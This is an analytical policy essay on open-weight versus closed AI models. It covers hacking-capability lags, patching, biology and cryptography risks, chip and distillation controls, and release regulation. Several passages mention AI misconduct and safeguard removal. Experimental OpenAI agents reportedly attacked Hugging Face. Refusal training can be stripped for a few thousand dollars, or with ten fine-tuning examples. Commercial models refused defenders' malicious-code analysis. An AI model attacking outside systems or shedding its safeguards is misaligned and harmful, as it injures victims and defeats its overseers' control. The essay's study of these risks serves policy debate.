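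In *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, Martin (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on the easiest of the new networks in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither completed the attack on the hardest network, which two newer OpenAI models had already completed. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better, because a model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The results are still good evidence that the two are at a similar level.

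Anthropic's restriction therefore gave defenders almost seven months before the weights of a comparable model became public. In June, Anthropic had expected many others to have such models within 6 to 12 months. Moonshot published one five months later.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) had argued in June that open-weight progress made the dispute over access pointless. The best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2, got only a third of the way through The Last Ones, so the restriction still had more than four months left. Uren was right that the restriction would not last, but defenders could do a lot in those months.

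### Comparing the lag with the time needed for repairs

On average, a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch. By convention, the finder publishes the details after 90 days or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch, which gives users time to install it. Even if the patch arrives on day 89, users have until about four and a half months after the discovery to update before the details are published. That is within the four-to-seven-month lag, so a single flaw found at the start of the lag is usually manageable. Delays come from thousands of flaws waiting for the same few maintainers, and from users who do not update.

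How much a lead helps an organisation depends on how soon the organisation starts preparing. Suppose a hospital needs nine months to replace vulnerable systems and attackers get a capable open-weight model after seven. The hospital is exposed for two months if it starts at once, but if it waits until the open-weight model appears, it is exposed for all nine and gains nothing from the restriction.

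A published security fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build exploits from Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. This worked against all six releases tested, while similar attempts against Chrome failed. Both browsers now update weekly, which the paper suggests may be too slow. It recommends keeping fixes private until they are ready to go out. Defenders have days to respond to this kind of attack, regardless of how long open-weight models took to catch up.

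In Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), experts said that AI would eventually help developers write software without such flaws, but that defenders would see the gains two to three years after attackers began to automate. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, however, predicts that defenders can now win "decisively". Both could be right, since Mozilla can fix and update Firefox much faster than a water company can replace its control systems. If the two-to-three-year estimate is right for most organisations, a seven-month lead covers only about 20 to 30 per cent of the time they need.

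### Attacks with open-weight models

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but not new in kind, and said good security practice would have stopped nearly all those it had seen.

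The rise began soon after Z.AI released GLM-5.3, which suggests that attackers may have been using it, but some were probably using closed models through resold access. The developer of a closed model can at least cut off such customers if it finds them.

October also brought so many disclosures of critical vulnerabilities that some people called it "Black October". A few weeks earlier, Nathan Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had come out in April. Lambert thought GLM-5.3 had reached the same threshold, and saw little public evidence of serious harm more than a month after its release. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by the argument but is more nervous about it, and concedes that "fine" is too mild a word for a period of expensive and difficult repairs.

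The events of the autumn support Lambert against the most alarming predictions, such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin's statement in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals would be "an actual disaster". But those events are weak evidence of what would have happened in April if criminals had had such a model then. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for almost five months and had repaired many of the worst flaws in widely used software. If an open-weight model did limited damage in September, that may be partly because the restriction had given defenders time to make these repairs.

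Defenders use open-weight models too. During the OpenAI agents' attack in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot adapt that quickly (The Next Web). Open weights particularly help defenders who have not been admitted to any closed developer's programme, but attackers get them on the same day.

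The next few months will be a harder test because Kimi K3.1 Pro is more capable and refused none of AISI's cyber tasks. Each successful attack in the tests cost about $42. The NCSC expects that in 2027 open-weight models will match the current best closed models, some of which have broken into AISI's hardest network.

### Why biology is different

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber tests. A comparable lead would be worth much less in biology, because defences take longer to build. A software company can send a patch to all its users in a day, but a vaccine has to be developed, tested, manufactured and delivered.

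Scientists published the genome of the coronavirus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and British and American regulators authorised the first vaccines that December. This was exceptionally fast, but two years after the genome was published, most people in low-income countries had not had a single dose. Cleaner indoor air, stocks of protective equipment and systems for detecting unknown diseases also take years to fund and build. Some measures are quicker, such as requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences.

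A lead of four to seven months would therefore cover only a small part of the work, unless governments started before the capability appeared. This makes the case for keeping dangerous capabilities out of open-weight models stronger for biology than for hacking, but it does not make a voluntary restriction last any longer.

### The withheld weaknesses in cryptography

In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries while testing unreleased models and told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say that there is no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan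 to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027.

On 8 December Anthropic announced that it would no longer let any customer use Claude to research ways of breaking encryption. Martin links this to reports that the US National Security Agency had pressed AI companies to curb such research. The block does not affect work done with open-weight models.

A secret method is harder to contain than a model. It may fit in a few pages, and someone who obtains it does not need a large computer for training. Other researchers also learned from the announcement that there was something to find, and the team that came close to matching AlphaFold 2 had little more information than that. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third could too.

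If open-weight models follow the announcement by the usual four to seven months, they could find the same weaknesses between April and July 2027. The two companies plan to have switched by around then, but many organisations will take longer. The US government had originally given its own systems until 2035. The forecast could easily be wrong, since the discoveries came before the announcement and nobody has published how much computing power they took. If the weaknesses affect the encryption of data, switching late also puts earlier messages at risk, because anyone who has intercepted and stored them could read them once the method is known.

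## Limits on chips, rented computing and distillation

Restraint by the leading developers has given defenders months, but defenders in biology and cryptography may need years. Governments can try to lengthen the lead by limiting outside developers' access to what they need to build a model. Advanced AI chips are easier to control than weights, which anyone can copy, because the chips depend on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the lithography machines needed for the most advanced ones. Large training runs are also hard to hide. By the earlier estimate, a run of 10^26 operations would occupy 29,000 H100 chips for 100 days and draw tens of megawatts.

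The United States began restricting chip sales to China in 2022. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes how the controls later grew to cover chipmaking equipment, rented computing and, in 2026, AI models themselves. The controls can slow the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI and Alibaba, but Mistral, Amazon and Thinking Machines can buy as many chips as they can afford.

### Chips

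Nvidia is not allowed to sell its Blackwell chips to China, but the policy on the older H200 has gone back and forth. In January 2026 the US government began to consider H200 exports case by case. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from that generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October, then stopped shipping them without saying why, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

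China's government also limits chip imports. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the government approved the first deliveries only in August. Each buyer's American licence is thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most must stay outside the mainland.

Chinese factories cannot yet fill the gap. Anthropic's *2028* cites a forecast that Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The percentage could drop even if Huawei's output does not, because Nvidia's may grow faster. The comparison leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. *2028* also cites another study, which estimates that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

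Smuggling makes up part of the difference. Anthropic reports that US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. At a server cost of about $40,000 per chip, which is plausible for the H100 generation, those servers would contain more than 60,000 chips. If one developer received them all, it could do two training runs of 10^26 operations at the same time.

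Smugglers can also use companies that look legitimate. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, recounts press reports about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. In November 2023, three weeks after the United States banned chip sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, a newly founded Singaporean firm became Megaspeed's owner. Four days later Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, but it later won a large order from Alibaba and bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. The sellers needed no licence because on paper the buyer was Singaporean. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it.

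Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules and had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips. In the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he added that no company can stop smuggling alone. The testimony did not settle how many chips China had obtained, which McGuire considers the most important question. If the number is large, the short lag of Chinese models shows that the controls leaked, but if it is small, Chinese developers can do without the chips more easily than supporters of the controls think.

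McGuire expects Congress to pass three further measures by the end of the year. The AI Overwatch Act would write the Blackwell ban into law for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking machines. The Chip Security Act would require companies to verify where their chips are, as Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) explains. Such checks could expose a chip that has moved from Malaysia to China, but they would not expose one that stays in Malaysia and is used by a Chinese customer.

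### Rented computing

For years, Chinese developers could legally rent chips that they could not buy, because US law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models in data centres in Southeast Asia. The House of Representatives voted 369–22 in January 2026 to close this gap, but the Senate did not act on the bill.

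The Commerce Department has now closed much of this gap by regulation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre that will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries. Data centres must check who owns and controls their customers. Those that already serve such companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Sending advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil now also requires a licence, unless the recipient belongs to an American company.

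The rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip speed, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. On the earlier assumptions, those chips would take more than seven months to complete a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's, so the threshold is low enough to hinder a serious developer. An operator cannot avoid it by splitting the work between linked data centres.

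A Chinese developer could still rent a few hundred chips from each of several unrelated companies. As with training over the internet, this works badly for pretraining but better for reinforcement learning. The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or posts, but the same chips can train a language model, so an operator must check what its customers are doing as well as who they are.

Ownership checks can also fail. Megaspeed would have passed a check that looked only at its address and immediate owner. McGuire also points to a gap inside the United States, where sellers may still supply chips to Chinese-owned firms. One such firm, Aivres, had been a main supplier to Megaspeed.

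The rule will test how much chips matter. If the reports about Southeast Asia are right, Alibaba and ByteDance will lose access to large training clusters in February unless they get licences. Their models should then fall further behind during 2027 than those of Chinese developers that relied less on foreign data centres.

### Distillation

Controls on distillation are meant to stop outsiders from training models on the answers of closed models. They can affect any developer that does this, including those in America or Europe.

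The simplest measure against distillation is to ban the accounts used for it, but they are hard to find. Anthropic's figures from February give 16 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 each, which a busy programmer could also reach. A cap on use would therefore miss many of these accounts, and Anthropic had to look for signs that linked them to one another. An operator who loses an account can also open another or buy access from a reseller.

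Strict identity checks would make this harder, but developers were not ready for them in mid-2026. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June to keep foreigners from using two of its models, the company could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

Developers can also limit what their models reveal, and many already hide the step-by-step reasoning. Rivals can still collect the final answers and use the model to grade other answers. Hiding the reasoning also removes a way for honest customers to check the model's work.

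The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill against distillation attacks, and Anthropic wants Congress to state clearly that they are illegal. Such a law would have most effect on resellers and others with money or offices in the United States. To penalise a developer in Beijing, the government would need other tools, such as the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may supply only under licence. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the government would almost certainly add some Chinese technology companies to the list. A listing would have less effect than it seems to on a company that already cannot buy advanced chips.

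Anthropic also asks for rules that make it easier for American developers to share information about such campaigns with one another and the government. Currently, an operator that one company catches can move to another. Sharing information would make that harder with few drawbacks, but it cannot stop anyone from learning from open-weight models instead.

According to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, officials had suggested that they would restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation, and companies campaigned against this in July. Their open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, defended distillation as a normal technique and asked governments to address concerns about it through targeted legal and commercial frameworks. Amodei endorsed that request in a reply on Anthropic's website.

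The letter is right that distillation is normal. DeepSeek distilled its own R1 into smaller models, and Thinking Machines used examples from a published Kimi model. Anthropic's complaint is about fraudulent accounts and the breach of its terms. A law that banned all training on another model's outputs would cover ordinary distillation as well as the conduct Anthropic objects to, and would probably hurt small open developers most.

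### How much longer the lag could become

The follower model from the section on fixed limits gives a rough idea of what these measures could achieve. Controls on chips and rented computing mainly slow outsiders' own research, although copying takes chips too. Measures against distillation slow only some copying, because outsiders also learn from papers and from people who change jobs.

The table starts from a four-month lag and assumes that half of the outsiders' progress is independent. The second column shows the eventual lag if the leaders keep advancing. The third shows how long a limit would hold if the leaders stopped once the lag had reached that length.

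| Effect of the controls | Lag | Time a fixed limit holds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 5.5 months |
| Copying a quarter slower | 5.3 months | 7.4 months |
| Copying half as fast | 8 months | 11 months |
| Independent research half as fast | 6 months | 11 months |
| Both half as fast | 12 months | 22 months |

The second row is probably closer to what account bans, hidden reasoning and information sharing could do together. Halving all copying would require outsiders to lose much more than access to closed models. Chip controls have a further advantage not shown in the table, because they still slow outsiders who have passed the limit and have nothing left to copy.

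These estimates are for Chinese developers, but the lag of open-weight models as a whole depends on the best one from any country. Even if the controls stopped every Chinese developer, the overall lag would at first grow only to six months, which is the lag of Amazon's Ergo. Chip rules against China cannot keep Amazon from publishing its models.

### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

Anthropic's *2028* describes two possible futures. In one, the United States and its allies close the gaps in their chip controls and stop large-scale distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, and China does not get models comparable to the best of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the other, they leave the gaps open, and Chinese models remain a few months behind while cheap Chinese data centres spread around the world.

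Anthropic argues that a close race makes companies release models too quickly and makes governments reluctant to regulate. This fits Amodei's later argument that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows. With a lead of 18 months, they could spend a year on safety research and still be ahead. But companies could also use the lead to sell more or advance faster instead of slowing down.

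In the follower model, controls that took full effect now would have to slow both research and copying by about 60 per cent to produce a 12-month lead by the end of 2028, and by more than 90 per cent to produce a 24-month lead. The frontier advances at a constant speed in the model, but Anthropic expects AI to speed up research most for those who have the most chips. In that case, weaker controls could be enough to produce the same leads.

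Critics reply that restrictions make rivals more inventive. Lawfare calls it a fallacy that the United States can stay ahead by denying AI capabilities to others. Scarcity did push Chinese developers towards more efficient methods, and outsiders everywhere benefit when those developers publish them. Anthropic answers that finding such methods takes chips too. Both effects are real, but it is hard to know how much scarcity spurs invention, since American developers with plenty of chips also look for more efficient methods.

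The controls also create customers for Chinese chipmakers. James reports that domestic chips now dominate the Chinese market. Anthropic notes that China began heavily subsidizing its chip industry years before the controls, and that China still lacks the most advanced chipmaking machines. It also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company, who called the effect of access to American chips "huge, really huge". For the next two years Anthropic's case looks stronger, because new factories take a long time to build. Over ten years, though, the controls could leave China with a chip industry that American rules cannot restrict.

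Another objection to chip controls is that Anthropic would profit from them. Moonshot and Z.AI sell cheaper alternatives to Claude, and fewer chips would make them weaker competitors. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* notes that *2028* appeared during Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating chip controls. In the July statement, Amodei responded to the charge of self-interest by opposing a ban on American businesses using Chinese open-weight models, the measure that would have protected Anthropic most directly. His opposition to the ban is some evidence of sincerity. Nvidia has the opposite interest, and Huang told the Senate that America is best served when the world's AI runs on American technology. Both sides' motives are a reason to check their figures, but they don't show which side is right.

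The controls may also make an agreement with China less likely. When three chip bills moved into the US defence bill in July, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Anthropic expects the opposite effect, because a large lead would give the United States more to bargain with. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, how cautious the leader can be depends on its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. If controls double both, the leader can be no more cautious than before. A government could reduce this problem by offering to relax the controls in return for verified limits, but only if it is willing to give up part of its lead.

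### Export law and published weights

The US government has also tried to control models directly. A January 2025 rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The rule exempted open-weight models, so a developer could publish a model's weights worldwide without the licence it would have needed to send them privately to one foreign company. By Kaplan's account of Anthropic's training runs, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would have fallen below the threshold. The government never enforced the rule, and the November regulation removed this category of weights from the control list.

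In June 2026 the Commerce Department used a different tool, a letter telling a single company, Anthropic, that it needed a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the letter covered any transfer of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to foreigners, including the company's own foreign employees. The government later lifted the restriction. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls it an open question whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt.

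US export rules generally do not cover information freely available to the public, including published model weights, and Just Security argues that controls on open models would have many gaps. Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3 online on 27 July, so a US order could not now stop people from using existing copies or prevent someone in a third country from downloading another.

Khawam concludes that export controls can still work after publication, "but only at the right chokepoints". Possible chokepoints, based on existing rules, include the chips and rented computing that the developer needs for its next model, the closed models it learns from, and its trade with American suppliers. Restricting these affects future models or the developer's business. Hardware controls are much weaker against a model that is already published. Kimi K3 fits on 18 H100 chips, while the rule on rented computing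 begins to apply at 760.

Anyone with a copy of a published model can also improve it cheaply, by removing its refusals for a few thousand dollars, training it further on a narrow task, or connecting it to better software tools. Amodei concedes in the July statement that chip controls help only indirectly against the misuse of open-weight models, by making it harder to train models beyond the reach of US law. To address the remaining misuse, Amodei proposes safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and says the tests would have to be global to be effective.

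## Limits on releasing weights, from safety tests to treaties

Controls on chips and distillation slow model training. Once a model exists, its developer or a government can still decide whether its weights go online. Proposed rules range from tests that developers run on their own models to a treaty that would stop anyone from training such a model.

### Tests that developers run themselves

The risk framework that Z.AI and Concordia AI published in November 2026 sets out a voluntary procedure. Tse and colleagues ask a developer to run worst-case tests before release, like those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, because a test of the unmodified model would show only the least that it can do. The developer then compares the result with what people can already get elsewhere and assigns the model to one of three zones:

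- Green: publish the weights, because the risk is acceptable even if someone maliciously modifies them.
- Yellow: release the model in stages, to vetted users, or as a hosted service while the tests continue.
- Red: suspend the release.

A capability that is tolerable in a monitored service can be too dangerous once the weights are published, so the thresholds are stricter for open models than for closed ones. They also depend on how well society is prepared, so the same model could be rated red this year and green once hospitals and water companies have better defences.

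The procedure is voluntary, and each developer assesses its own models. The zones depend on an overall judgement instead of a score, so two honest developers could place the same model in different zones. Tse and colleagues cite Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 as good practice, but the model was a hard case by their own standard. Anthropic had compared GLM-5.3's hacking ability to that of Claude Mythos Preview, and removing the model's refusals costs only a few thousand dollars.

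The testing that the framework requires also depends on how a model compares with the closed frontier. A model well below the frontier needs only a light evaluation, while one that exceeds it needs the most intensive tests and an outside audit. This would work well during a voluntary stop, because outsiders would face stricter tests as they passed the leaders. But while the frontier keeps moving, a model can count as well below it and still be more dangerous than anything that existed a year earlier. Tse and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to review regularly whether many small increases in risk have added up. They leave out the risk of losing control of AI systems, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

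Official guidance in China is similarly mild. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, calls on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and specify prohibited uses. The stricter Chinese measures on AI technology exports, described earlier, are still in draft.

### Mandatory testing

In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei proposed compulsory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He wants to use the tests to decide whether a given open model is too risky, instead of deciding in advance about open models as a class.

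The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, an American bill from 2025, would apply to developers that start a training run above 10^26 operations, and it counts open-source release as deployment, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. They could not deploy a model without complying, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

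Those penalties are serious, but the bill would miss most of the models this problem concerns. Training Kimi K2.5 took about a seventeenth of the compute threshold, by Epoch AI's estimate, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below it too. Even if Congress lowered the threshold, it would be hard to collect a fine from a Chinese developer that has no American assets and uploads its weights to a Chinese platform such as ModelScope. This is why Amodei wants China to take part in the testing.

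The Trump administration has also drawn up a framework for reviewing models, which Conner (2026) calls a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. The government had not published the framework by mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. This uncertainty especially affects developers that want to publish weights, because they cannot undo a release.

American courts may treat weights as speech protected by the First Amendment, which would make a rule requiring permission before publishing them hard to defend. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. The free-speech objection is stronger for open weights than for closed services, because putting a file online is more like publishing a text than selling a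 service is.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, which is already law, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and publishing the weights doesn't exempt the developer. Under the Act's Code of Practice, such developers evaluate their models, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and protect against cyberattacks. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to withdraw a model from the market, though this does not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

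The threshold is a tenth of the one in the American bill, but Kimi K2.5 still reaches only 58 per cent of it. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities are comparable.

Changes that other people make to a model after release are harder to regulate. Someone who modifies a model takes on the developer's duties only if the change is significant. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) points out that removing a model's refusals takes very little computing power, so the most dangerous modifications are too small to count as significant. In one experiment, researchers undermined the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than $0.20. The weakness is not unique to open weights, since GPT-3.5 Turbo was a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune, but OpenAI can inspect or stop fine-tuning on its own service.

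### Purchasing bans

A government can also restrict who uses a model. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published 12 recommendations on Chinese open-weight models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the recommendations include barring the models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Companies would also list the AI models inside their products.

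The rule would bind contractors and infrastructure companies, and a contractor that broke it could lose its contracts. Compliance would be hard to check because, as the House Homeland Security Committee notes, renamed and modified copies of models are difficult to trace. The chairmen want to act early because removing Chinese telecoms equipment from American networks required a $5 billion programme.

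Such a ban could reduce American dependence on Chinese suppliers and the risk of hidden flaws, but it would do almost nothing about misuse. The committee's report describes an attacker who breached several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A purchasing ban would not have stopped that attacker. Amodei makes the same objection to a wider ban on use by American businesses, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate companies.

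### A ban on publishing or hosting

The strictest domestic rule would ban publishing or hosting certain weights. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask whether a government could implement such a ban and how it would affect countries that want control over the technology they depend on.

An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that a ban on open models that fail safety tests is enforceable. Most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these companies are subject to American law. The essay also answers the objection that only outlaws would then have dangerous models. Government bans on guns and copyright infringement still reduce harm, even though some people ignore them.

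This is right about casual users and most businesses. But illegal copies of films remain easy to find despite copyright law, and the same could happen with banned weights. Kimi K3, at 1.4 terabytes, fits on a portable drive. A criminal group could keep using it on its own servers, or on servers rented in a country without a ban.

A ban would work best on models that nobody has published yet. An American developer would probably obey, so there would be no weights to copy. But a Chinese developer could still publish at home, and attackers would then get the weights while law-abiding American defenders could not use them. The ban would harm those defenders unless a closed developer gave them something as good.

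Political support for a ban could grow quickly after a disaster. Astral Codex Ten expects that governments would ban open models long before the internet collapsed if the models caused billions of dollars in hacking damage. Such a ban could stop the release of stronger models but not recall the one that did the damage. That might be acceptable for hacking, where attacks usually do limited harm and victims can repair their systems. It is much less reassuring for pandemics, because the first serious attack could be catastrophic.

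### The case for openness

Supporters of open weights rarely deny the risks. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter that 235 companies signed in July 2026, concedes that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. According to dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, an essay by a supporter of open weights, people disagree about when the risks justify restricting a release, and about whether restrictions would improve safety or mainly concentrate power in the largest companies.

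The letter argues that closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, whereas anyone can examine open ones. The summer's events partly support this. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from OpenAI, a closed developer, and the public knew nothing about their behaviour until OpenAI disclosed it. But a duty to publish the weights of released models would not have exposed experimental agents inside the company. Independent evaluators with access to internal models would have had a better chance of discovering their behaviour.

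Open models also help defenders when closed models refuse their requests. Hall recounts in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 during the attack only after commercial American models had refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies give special access to researchers who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Programmes for vetted users can solve part of this problem, but they don't help a defender who is already under attack and hasn't applied.

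Amodei agrees with much of the letter, including its points about competition and customers' control over their own systems. But he doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. He gives the example of biology, where a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence against it would take years even in the best case.

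The evidence so far supports the letter more in cybersecurity, where software companies can repair many flaws within weeks, and Amodei more in biology. Amodei wants rigorous tests before release to settle such questions, but these tests mostly measure how much a model could help an attacker. Its benefits to thousands of hospitals, companies and researchers are harder to measure in advance, so relying only on these tests may bias decisions against releasing weights.

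The letter's strongest argument is probably the one about concentrated power, which no laboratory test can settle. A few companies that control the best models could raise prices, cut off customers or become single points of failure. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that he also questions leaving the most powerful systems in so few hands. The concern is greater outside the United States and China. Gomes cites studies that found that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, 30 of them with the chips AI needs, and that the United States has about three quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters. For most other countries, published weights are the only realistic way to run a capable model under their own control. These countries still depend on foreign developers for the next model, so open weights spread the use of AI much more than the ability to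 build it.

### Whether restrictions push demand out of sight

Gomes argues that restricting open models without offering a supervised alternative moves demand to less visible channels, such as smuggled chips, foreign providers and unauthorised tools. The paper cites a network, broken up by American prosecutors, that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. It also cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

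Both examples show that people evade restrictions, but not that the restrictions increased the total risk. The survey is about employees who break company rules, often perhaps with ordinary chatbots, so it is weak evidence about people who want to build weapons. Restrictions would also reduce visibility less than the argument implies, because nobody monitors an open model running on a private computer, whether it is legal or not.

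The argument is stronger against bans on hosting, because cloud companies can notice some suspicious use of open models on their servers and would no longer see it if customers moved abroad. The argument is weak against testing before release, which leaves approved models freely available.

Gomes would keep weights open and put the controls in the chips instead. A chip could prove what kind of work it was doing, and large jobs without such proof would run only up to a limit. An international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would oversee the system. The many chips already in use lack this feature, and small models run on ordinary computers, so for years the plan would cover mainly new data centres.

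### Safer American open models

Others want the United States to compete with Chinese open models by offering safer ones. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, makes three proposals:

- The government promises to pay tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. It pays only on delivery.
- Government agencies prefer secure American open models where they need to customise a model or run it themselves.
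- The closed developers sell American open-weight developers the right to distil their models.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes giving the leading developers the antitrust exemption they want so that they can cooperate on security and against distillation. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. In September, Congress was considering a narrower bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

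These plans would give businesses a safer option, but an attacker can still choose the least restricted model. The plans could reduce misuse indirectly if American models took so many customers that Chinese developers could no longer afford to publish theirs. State support for those developers makes that less likely.

Hedlin's plan could also shorten the time defenders have. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, is almost six months behind the closed frontier. If subsidies and legal distillation cut that gap to two months, everyone would get new capabilities sooner, including dangerous ones unless developers had reliably removed them. Methods for removing them have worked only in small models so far. A careful version of the plan would therefore fund durable safeguards before frontier performance.

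### Compulsory publication

In *An open letter to Dario*, software engineer Jake Gold (2026) proposes the opposite of a ban. Companies would have to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public, though internal and research models would be exempt. Gold argues that any other rules for slowing the frontier will protect the leading companies, because only they understand the technology well enough to help write the rules and only they can afford the lawyers to comply with them. He favors a duty to publish because it is simple and the leading companies would lose the most from it.

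Gold says the law would slow AI down but does not explain how. It would probably do so by lowering profits. Hosting companies would compete to sell each published model at close to the cost of running it, so its developer could not recover the cost of research and training, and investors would spend less on the next model. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports that Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, has called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" for this reason, but it disputes the claim.

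Cutting profits would probably slow frontier AI development, but it is unclear by how much. Chinese developers continue to publish strong models despite heavy losses, with help from state funds, and Google and Meta could pay for research with advertising revenue.

The law would also remove the lag between closed and open models. Suppose open models are now four months behind, and the law slows the frontier to a fraction *v* of its present speed. A capability that the leaders would reach in *d* months at the present speed becomes openly available after *d* + 4 months without the law and after *d*/*v* months with it. The law therefore delays open access only when *d* is greater than 4*v*/(1 − *v*).

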